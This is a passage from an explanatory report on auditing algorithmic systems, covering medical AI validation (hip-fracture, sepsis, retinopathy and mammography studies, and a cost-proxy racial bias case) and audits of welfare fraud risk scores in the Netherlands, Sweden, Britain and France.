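Evaluation reports often omit what access auditors had and how they were selected. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, by both developers and outside evaluators. Only seven specified the auditors' access and resources. Three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these mostly concerned people hired as a human comparison group. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for describing what they evaluated but only 0.15 for integrity. Of 21 laws, guidelines and company policies, only two called for disclosure of auditors' access.

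The researchers also interviewed ten specialists, including people who design evaluations and write the reports. Several wanted guidance on how long an evaluation should take, because companies' pressure to release products quickly can cut it short. They also pointed out that outsiders need companies' voluntary cooperation to access proprietary models.

A card can reveal these problems but can't solve them. It takes time to complete, which is a burden for small organisations, and readers can't easily check whether the entries are true. A bad audit can also get full marks if it is reported openly, because Staufer and colleagues scored how thoroughly auditors reported their work, not how well they did it.

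A statement of what would make the findings out of date may be the most useful entry in a sociotechnical audit report, but none of the 20 reports included one. Staufer and colleagues' examples are further training of the model and a change in where people use it. In a child-welfare office, findings could also go out of date when experienced staff leave.

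## How medical AI is audited

Auditors of medical AI can often find out later whether the program was right. If it detects a hip fracture on an X-ray, for example, the patient will usually have surgery soon afterwards, which can confirm the fracture. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) drew its test cases from a set with 640 hip fractures, of which surgeons had treated 585 (91%). Scans, reports and at least six months of follow-up helped to settle the other cases. An auditor of hiring software rarely learns whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well.

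Medicine also has a tradition of clinical trials, and regulators license devices before sale. According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, the United States cleared its first AI eye-screening product in 2018, after a trial with 900 patients. The product had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom a test correctly identifies as not having it, or 100% minus the false positive rate.

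A licence covers a product and its stated use, but doesn't show how well the product works in a particular hospital. People also disagree about how much the EU's AI Act should add to the existing licensing of medical devices.

### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts the five stages of Raji and colleagues' internal audit for healthcare. It divides the work between the developer, who can change the software, and the user, usually a hospital, which can change only how it uses the software. Auditors are meant to look for the worst mistake a system could make rather than its best possible performance.

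| Stage | What the hospital does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Checks that its planned use matches the intended use, and decides what the tool should improve | States the intended use and the likely benefits |
| Mapping | Traces the patient's path before and after the tool, and lists what could go wrong | Lists known weaknesses, including any that the training data suggest |
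| Artifact collection | Describes the data from its own patients | Describes the training and test data |
| Testing | Studies errors and compares groups of patients | Does the same, and also tries to make the system fail |
| Reflection | Adds human checks, limits the use or withdraws the tool | Retrains the model, or changes its threshold or intended use |

Scoping can rule out some uses before any testing. The hip-fracture model can't read X-rays that show metal implants, which made up 18,981 of the 69,344 hip images (27%) at the Adelaide hospital that supplied its training data. A hospital that expected the model to read every hip X-ray would discover the problem during scoping.

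For artifact collection, Liu and colleagues give low priority to obtaining the full training data, because a model's errors in training often have little to do with its errors in use. They also think an auditor who can submit new cases and see the outputs gets most of the benefit of white-box access. Casper and colleagues ask for more, because they consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit.

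Testing has three parts. In exploratory error analysis, the auditor examines every known mistake and looks for what they have in common. In subgroup testing, the auditor compares performance between groups. Some groups, such as men and women, are obvious, but others take medical knowledge to identify. One model for detecting a collapsed lung had an AUC of 0.94 on X-rays that showed a chest drain and 0.77 on the rest. (The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5.) A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did best on patients doctors had already diagnosed.

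In adversarial testing, the auditor tries to make the system produce errors. Researchers who tested a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays in this way found that shoulder position and the markers for left and right could cause errors.

At the reflection stage, the hospital may decide to stop using the tool for patients on whom it performs badly. Liu and colleagues warn that this could create a two-tier service if those patients then receive worse care. They also suggest agreeing on "hard stop" thresholds in advance. If the tool's performance falls below one, the hospital withdraws it at once.

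### Scoring one failure

The mapping stage includes a failure mode and effects analysis, the engineering method that Raji and colleagues also borrowed. The auditors list the ways in which each step could fail, then rank them by a risk priority number:

risk priority number = occurrence × severity × lack of detectability

*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) works through an invented example in which a model looks for tumours on a scan and a doctor interprets the result. The paper scores possible failures from 1 to 10 on factors including occurrence and detectability. An occurrence score of 10 means the failure happens more than 5% of the time, and a detectability score of 10 means staff would notice it in at most 20% of cases.

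| Failure | Occurrence | Severity | Lack of detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unreliable model gives a faulty result, such as missing a tumour | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| A doctor misinterprets the data | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| The model receives unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| The hardware fails | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The missed tumour ranks first mainly because it is so hard to notice. Mercolli and colleagues suggest giving doctors more time and requiring a second doctor to approve each decision. If these measures reduced the detectability score from 10 to 4, the number would fall from 240 to 96, although the model would be no better.

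The scores are judgements, and multiplying them can hide important differences. A failure with the same severity, an occurrence score of 10 and a detectability score of 3 would also get 240, but a common error that staff usually notice needs a different remedy from a rare one they almost never notice. Liu and colleagues therefore advise using the number only to decide which risks to address first, and never as a measure of safety. The hip-fracture audit used scales of 1 to 4 and left out detectability because staff would have found most of the failures equally hard to notice.

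### What the hip-fracture audit found

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues first compared the model with five radiologists on 200 hips with fractures and 200 without. The model's AUC was 0.994, and the radiologists' was 0.969. On 81 X-rays from Stanford University's hospital in California, the model's AUC was still 0.980.

At the threshold chosen in Adelaide, however, the model's sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0% at Stanford. It missed 10 of the 40 fractures, and the researchers considered it unusable there. The AUC had barely changed because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the Stanford fractures still ranked above nearly all the healthy hips. But many of them scored below the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to 97.4% and reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. The researchers chose the lower threshold after seeing the results, so a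 hospital would have to confirm it on new patients.

During the error analysis, a radiologist noticed that several of the model's mistakes involved abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease. The team then searched all 400 images for similar cases and found six. The model had got three of them wrong, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall. It had also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would probably have spotted easily. The team had found nothing unusual when it compared results by age and sex.

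Three errors in six cases is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 12% to 88%. The team also measured that rate on the same images in which it had noticed the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings are not statistically reliable and treat them as leads for further testing.

This audit took place before any clinical use, so it couldn't test the hospital's part of the method. In *The Medical Algorithmic Audit*, Kale, Liu and Denniston (2022) planned to test that part on a skin-cancer tool already in use at a Birmingham hospital trust, and to interview staff about whether the audit helped them find safety problems.

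### Cost in place of illness

None of these tests would reveal a fault in the ground truth. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and dedicated nurses. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors for consideration.

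The researchers had the program's inputs, its scores and the quantity it was built to predict, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker.

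The program predicted the cost of a patient's care, which the developer used as a proxy for need. It predicted cost fairly accurately for both Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs in the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But for the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than white patients' care, probably because Black patients had less access to care or had reason to distrust it. A program that predicted cost correctly would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

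To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. In the simulation, Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5% of those who automatically qualified.

That much-quoted figure relies on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, which no program can know in advance. The researchers also trained new models on three different targets, which gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve:

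| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The doctors had done much less to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

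The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of health, since people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. If this affected Black patients more, the true gap was larger.

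### Nurses, cameras and slow connections

Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retina specialists when Google introduced a system that looks for the disease in photographs taken by nurses. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

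Researchers found that conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. Retinal Physician reports that the system in Thailand rejected between 8% and 39% of images for poor quality, and that bad lighting and unreliable internet connections disrupted screening. The rejected images would get no result, however accurate the system was on the others, and a test on clear photographs would not reveal this problem.

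*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* was a larger study of accuracy, covering 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened patients' sight. It also led to 2,412 referrals (31.5% of patients), but this total combines referrals for eye disease, poor vision and unreadable images, so it doesn't show how many people had to make another trip because of a bad photograph.

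Accuracy studies and observation therefore complement each other. The nurses could not have told Beede's team how often the system missed disease, and the team could not have learned from the accuracy figure that correcting the lighting might help more than a better model. Google employees took part in the fieldwork, so it was not an independent audit. But Google had little reason to exaggerate faults in its own product, which makes the unfavourable findings more credible.

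### A sepsis alert at a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it adequately.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked its scores against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the developer's own figures. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more:

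- Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%).
- The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which about 12% involved sepsis.
- It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. That is one for every 38 flagged stays.

The last figure is the most informative for a hospital, because an alert is of little use when a doctor is already treating the patient. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent skill may have come from detecting that doctors had already started treatment.

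Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was over how to define sepsis. A member of the Michigan team accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said that Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). An auditor who had used the billing codes as ground truth might have approved the model.

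### The updated model at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the model through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it first. They compared the systems at the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

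| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere, and an analysis by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major unexplained differences. However, the right threshold varied so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but only one in five of its flagged patients developed sepsis, because the condition was rarest there.

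The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, since the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. If those patients count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory, as the last row of the table shows.

The results also depend on what the auditor counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays and reported an AUC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 counting every prediction separately. The first method is the usual one. It takes the highest of what may be hundreds of scores, while a nurse has to respond to the current score. A hospital that wants a list of patients to watch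 may reasonably use the higher figure, but one that plans to interrupt staff with alerts should look at the lower one.

### A randomised trial of mammography

Even a thorough accuracy study doesn't establish whether patients benefit. The 2026 sepsis study, for example, was not designed to measure deaths. A randomised trial can answer such questions.

In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. The trial compared screening by radiologists with AI support to screening by pairs of radiologists without it.

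| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 12% fewer, not statistically significant | – |

There were no more false alarms with AI, and interim results had shown a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload.

The cancers found between screenings matter because a higher detection rate does not always help patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, about 74 were found at screening and 26 between screenings. If the groups were the same size, the published figures imply that about 95 were found at screening and 23 between screenings in the group with AI. Screening with AI therefore found roughly 21 more cancers, but only about three fewer appeared later, and that difference could be due to chance. Some of the other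 additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help to tell these cases apart.

The trial is strong evidence that AI support can maintain or improve detection with less work in a programme like Sweden's. It tested the whole arrangement, including how radiologists responded to the software, which a test of the model alone could not do. But an average result from one programme doesn't show whether the same threshold will suit another hospital's scanners and patients. Liu and colleagues reproduce results for an eye-screening system whose specificity ranged from 73.3% to 92.2% across ten groups of patients. A hospital therefore still needs a local audit to check that its own installation performs as expected.

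### Language models

The methods above suit software with a narrow task and a limited set of outputs. A language model may both summarise a patient's record and suggest a diagnosis, and it can be wrong in ways that don't fit into a table of true and false positives. An auditor could still follow Liu and colleagues' stages for one use at a time. For discharge summaries, the failures to look for might include an invented diagnosis or a missing drug allergy. The missing allergy would probably score high for being hard to detect, because nothing in a fluent summary indicates what it leaves out.

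Accuracy alone is also not enough to judge medical AI. The study of 46 physicians showed that a language model can raise doctors' average accuracy and still lead them to give up correct answers. An audit of a model for clinicians should therefore include cases in which the model's advice is wrong, to measure automation bias. When patients consult a chatbot directly, no clinician is there to notice a mistake, so the same error should get a higher risk score. The chatbot's answers may also vary with the patient's earlier conversations, as Wang and colleagues found for medical benchmark questions.

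Language models can also help auditors. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, medical physicists and software developers asked several models to suggest ways a radiotherapy planning tool could fail, hoping to find risks that experts had overlooked. They varied their prompts to get as many ideas as possible. Varying the prompts makes sense for drawing up a list, but people who know the clinic still have to decide which risks are real.

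### Late diagnoses, small groups and new versions

Outcomes are hard to check. The 2026 sepsis study counted a case only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so it missed any patient whose sepsis nobody treated. An alert could also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert look correct. This effect was probably small, because the researchers found no change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced, and the hospitals had already used alerts from the old one. In cancer screening, an auditor may have to wait until the next round to learn what the software missed.

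Small groups are hard to audit even in large hospitals. The hip-fracture team found six abnormal cases among 400 images. At that rate, finding 100 would require labeling about 6,700 images. The team also had no data on race or ethnicity, so it could not test for differences between those groups.

Software updates can make an audit obsolete. The 2021 results for Epic's model don't apply to the 2022 version, although more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. Because each hospital can adjust the new version, two hospitals with the same product may be running different models. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not say how well the new version works without adjustment. A hospital should record which version it audited and repeat at least the basic checks after each update.

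### The cost to small hospitals

Hospitals often install sepsis models without testing them on their own patients. For a small hospital, having too few sepsis cases may be a greater obstacle to testing than the price. To estimate a sensitivity of around 60% to within five percentage points, an auditor needs about 370 patients with sepsis. At MetroHealth's rate of 2.2%, finding that many would take nearly 17,000 visits. A hospital with 5,000 visits a year would need more than three years, and the software might have changed by then.

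Few doctors are trained to audit AI systems. Liu and colleagues point out that an audit requires clinical, statistical and computing skills that medical schools don't teach together. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists nevertheless recommends that each imaging department appoint a radiologist to audit its AI systems regularly.

Hospitals could share some of this work. In the 2026 sepsis study, each health system ran the same analysis on its own records and sent only the results to be combined, so no patient data left the site. Small hospitals could do the same with a common script, but combining their results would hide the local differences that make local validation necessary. The pooled results would be most useful for rare groups of patients. Each hospital could check its own threshold, which takes fewer cases, and its number of alerts, which takes none.

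Problems with equipment and routines are easier to find. In *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka developed a workshop in which staff use printed cards to discuss 11 common problems, including poor physical conditions, disrupted workflows and extra labour. They tried it with 26 managers, data scientists and care workers at two British organisations. Participants found that it helped them see how the software and their working practices were connected, but they considered the ready-made solutions too prescriptive. The trial didn't measure whether the workshop prevented failures. Still, a clinic could hold one in an afternoon, and the nurses in Thailand could have pointed out without statistics that a room's lighting was spoiling the photographs.

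## How welfare algorithms are audited

In several European countries, an algorithm helps welfare agencies choose whom to investigate. An agency finds out whether a claim was wrong only if somebody investigates it, so an auditor knows most about the people the algorithm picked and little about everyone else. Hospitals have less of this problem because they often find out later which patients were ill, whatever their software predicted.

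### From a score to a sanction

A welfare risk score estimates how likely a claim is to contain an error or fraud. The program that calculates the score learns from past investigations, in which officials recorded whether they found anything wrong. Amsterdam's program scored new applications, while Rotterdam's scored people already on benefits. In both cities, a high score could send a person's file to investigators.

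The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city investigates people who apply for or receive welfare. Investigators may request bank records, summon people to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. They may then reject an application, recommend a lower payment or, if the person already receives benefits, demand money back. An investigation can harm people who have done nothing wrong by delaying money they need. In more than half of Amsterdam's investigations of applications, officials find no wrongdoing.

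Claimants can't opt out of being scored, since there is no other welfare office to go to. This also limits what auditors can test, because testing a live score may send investigators to people who never agreed to take part.

Over six years, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. A risk-scoring algorithm helped select parents for investigation, although the extent of its role remains unclear.

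### What random checks reveal

Suppose an agency pays benefits to 1,000 people, and 100 of their claims contain a serious error. The agency's program flags 100 claims, and investigators find serious errors in 40 of them. An auditor who has only the records of these investigations will conclude that the program caught every known error. The program will also seem to have flagged every claim without a serious error, because the only such claims in the records are the 60 it flagged.

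Suppose the agency also investigates a random sample of 90 of the 900 unflagged people and finds six errors. Each of the 90 represents ten people, so the auditor can estimate that the program missed 60 errors and was correct not to flag the other 840 people.

| | Flagged cases only | With the random check |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors | 40 | 40 + 60 = 100 |
| Honest claims | 60 | 60 + 840 = 900 |
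| Sensitivity | 40/40 = 100% | 40/100 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 60/60 = 100% | 60/900 = 6.7% |
| Share of flagged people who did nothing wrong | 60/100 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. The last row is the same in both columns because it concerns only flagged people. The corrected sensitivity is still imprecise because it is based on six errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 59%.

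Selective labels also distort what a program learns. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 500 claimants each, and one claim in ten contains an error in both places. If officials have checked 200 people in the first and 50 in the second, they will have found about 20 errors in the first and five in the second. A program that treats every unchecked claim as correct will learn that the first neighbourhood is four times as risky. Random checks of 100 people in each neighbourhood would find about ten errors in each.

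In the first example, random checks subject 84 honest people whom nobody suspected to an investigation. An agency can reduce the harm by not letting the results affect a person's benefits, but the checks are still intrusive.

### Taking Rotterdam's model apart

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a risk score to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a nonprofit newsroom, chose to examine the city's system after sending more than 100 freedom-of-information requests to agencies in a dozen countries, and published its findings with the magazine WIRED.

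*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes what the journalists obtained from Rotterdam over nearly two years. The city handed over the source code for its welfare algorithm, the list of variables, its own performance reports and eventually the trained model. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead. The journalists then found that the city had accidentally included real records, without names or postcodes, in the code behind the charts.

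The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 variables, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The journalists first compared the scores of real groups in the data, such as men and women. They then made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. The second test isolates the effect of the gender variable, because nothing else differs between the copies.

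The two tests can produce different results. Women's average score was about 0.01 higher than men's in the real data, but changing only the gender variable produced a gap of almost 0.02, because other differences between men and women had offset about half the effect. For parents, the gap shrank instead. They were about 1.7 times as common among high scorers as in the data overall, but having one child raised that ratio only to 1.09 when everything else stayed the same.

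The journalists also changed several variables at once to build profiles based partly on people they had interviewed. They counted a score as high if it fell in the top tenth of the training data.

| Comparison | How much likelier a high score was |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch instead of good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 times |
| Mother with financial problems instead of a man with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
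| Migrant mother instead of a single Dutch man | More than 5 times |

These figures show how the model treated different people but not how often it was wrong about them. Rotterdam did not release the outcomes of the investigations, so Braun and colleagues could not calculate error rates for each group. Some of the altered profiles may also describe people who are very rare, such as someone over 60 with a young child.

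The training data were unrepresentative. About half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those the city had investigated at random. Only 52 were under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Yet age was the model's most important variable, and being young raised the score.

Rotterdam's code included a script for checking whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not run the script. It had nevertheless paused the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published. According to the Pulitzer Center, external auditors backed by the government had found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data risked biased results. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that examining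 the model's categories and their history in Dutch welfare could have revealed the biases before anyone used the model. That would have required far fewer resources than a two-year investigation, but it could not have shown how large each effect was.

### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid such mistakes. The program was to replace the caseworker who decides which applications go to investigators. The city wanted it to flag fewer people and find more errors, and projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

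The designers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that shows how much each variable adds to a score. They used 15 variables, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

Before using the scores on anyone, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged. These checks had no consequences for applicants. The city also measured its own caseworkers' errors, which few agencies do before introducing an algorithm.

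Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model by four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

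The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of the measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse by the measure listed third in the table, because flags on them were more often mistaken. The measures give different results because the share of applications labelled as worth investigating also differed between the groups. Inferred from the table, that share was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. The labels came from officials' judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation.

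Amsterdam chose the second measure as its audit criterion because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This measure is also more practical, because an auditor can calculate it from the outcomes of flagged cases alone, whereas the last measure requires knowing how many unflagged people had done nothing wrong.

By the city's criterion, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

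### Reweighting the past

The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. If officials had flagged 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones as worth investigating, the average would be 50. In the usual version of the technique, each flagged non-Western case would count as 50/60, or 0.83 of a case, and each flagged Western case as 50/40, or 1.25. The analysts would adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction. Nationality would then no longer predict the label in the reweighted data.

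On the test data, Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged at nearly the same rate, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were mistaken grew substantially, as did the gap between parents and other applicants, and the city had not checked results for parents.

Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is a slight overstatement. The measures do conflict, as they did for COMPAS, but a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once. If a designer finds that one gap has grown, the increase may have been avoidable.

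Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected that equal results for migrants as a whole do not guarantee equal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes. An auditor can test these smaller groups, but each division leaves fewer cases, and soon there are too few to detect a difference.

### The claimants' council

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte about its welfare algorithm, and all of them approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. It first heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021. After its feedback, the city reduced the number of variables and dropped age, but the council still wanted the project to end. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights.

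Its letter argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The arithmetic supports this concern. A program that caught all of the roughly 30 fraudulent applications in every 1,000, but also flagged 10% of the other 970, would lead investigators to 97 people who had committed no fraud, more than three for every fraudster. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt if nobody notices them early.

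Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed and said there was "too much emotion" in the group. But the council's objection did not depend on the model's error rates, so the city could not have answered it with any bias test. Before the city ran its tests, council members had also foreseen that the system would discriminate.

### The live pilot and its end

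In 2023, the city used the reweighted Smart Check model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It was also biased in the opposite direction from the original model. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

More than half the cases in the model's training data were worth investigating, whereas the usual process flagged only about 7% of people. That mismatch could explain why the model flagged too many applications, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have solved that problem. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance. If the pilot had equal numbers of men and women and wrongly flagged about a tenth of them, a 22% gap would not be statistically significant.

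The accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, leaving the city nothing to compare it with. Without that comparison, a pilot can show that a model is biased, but not whether it is more biased than the caseworkers it would replace.

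De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he could not have justified a system with so much bias. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam's openness made an outside audit possible. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only totals for eight demographic divisions. Other agencies could copy this arrangement, but outsiders must trust the agency's figures, and Amsterdam could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

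### Swedish and British tests of systems in use

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency introduced a risk score in 2013 and used it to select parents who claimed benefits for looking after sick children. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and Lighthouse Reports (2024) obtained data on thousands of applicants and found that the system discriminated against women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a degree. According to Amnesty International, they could get the data only because a public inspectorate had already requested the same data for its own work.

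The journalists applied six measures of fairness, so their conclusion did not depend on the choice of one. They also found that the system was poor at identifying men and rich people who had committed fraud, according to Computer Weekly. Measuring this requires outcomes for people the system did not flag, such as those in a random sample. Computer Weekly reported in November 2025 that the agency took the system out of use during an inquiry by the data protection authority.

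In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. The department's own audit, a February 2024 analysis, compared outcomes between groups and found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this only after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom-of-information request.

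The department argued that the system raised no immediate concern about discrimination because an official always makes the final decision. The analysis of outcomes could not prove this, because the claim is about how officials respond to flags. Child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania did override their risk score, but other studies have found people following bad advice. The released version showed that a disparity existed but left out which age groups or nationalities fared worse, because officials feared that fraudsters would exploit the information.

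### Reading the French code

The French family benefits fund, CNAF, calculates more than 13 million risk scores a month. In January 2026 it introduced a new model and published the code. According to CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the score estimates the risk of an overpayment of more than €600 over six months. The designers left out nationality, gender, address and previous checks, but considered including people's economic situation unavoidable.

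With the code, outsiders can see how much each variable matters. The model uses logistic regression, so each variable has an odds ratio, the number by which it multiplies the odds of an overpayment. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief for a group of campaigning organisations, lists many of these ratios. The model has two parts, one of which will eventually replace the other. In the replacement, receiving more than €1,400 a month in benefits has an odds ratio of 2.9, which would raise a 10% risk to about 24%. An income of twice the minimum wage has an odds ratio of 0.4, which would lower a 10% risk to about 4%.

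But the code does not reveal everything. Almost all single parents fall into a category with an odds ratio of 1, which neither raises nor lowers their scores. An auditor who read only that line would find no bias against them. The minutes of a meeting of CNAF's ethics committee, CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), give the outcomes:

| Group of files | Share from single parents |
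|---|---|
| Long and large overpayments | 27% |
| Top 5% of scores, old model | 43% |
| Top 1% of scores, old model | 49% |

Long overpayments appear in 31% of single parents' files, against 18% of all files, but single parents' share of the top scores is much larger than their share of long overpayments. This is because other factors in the score, such as benefits received, are more common among them. In the new model, single parents still make up 40–43% of the top 5% of scores.

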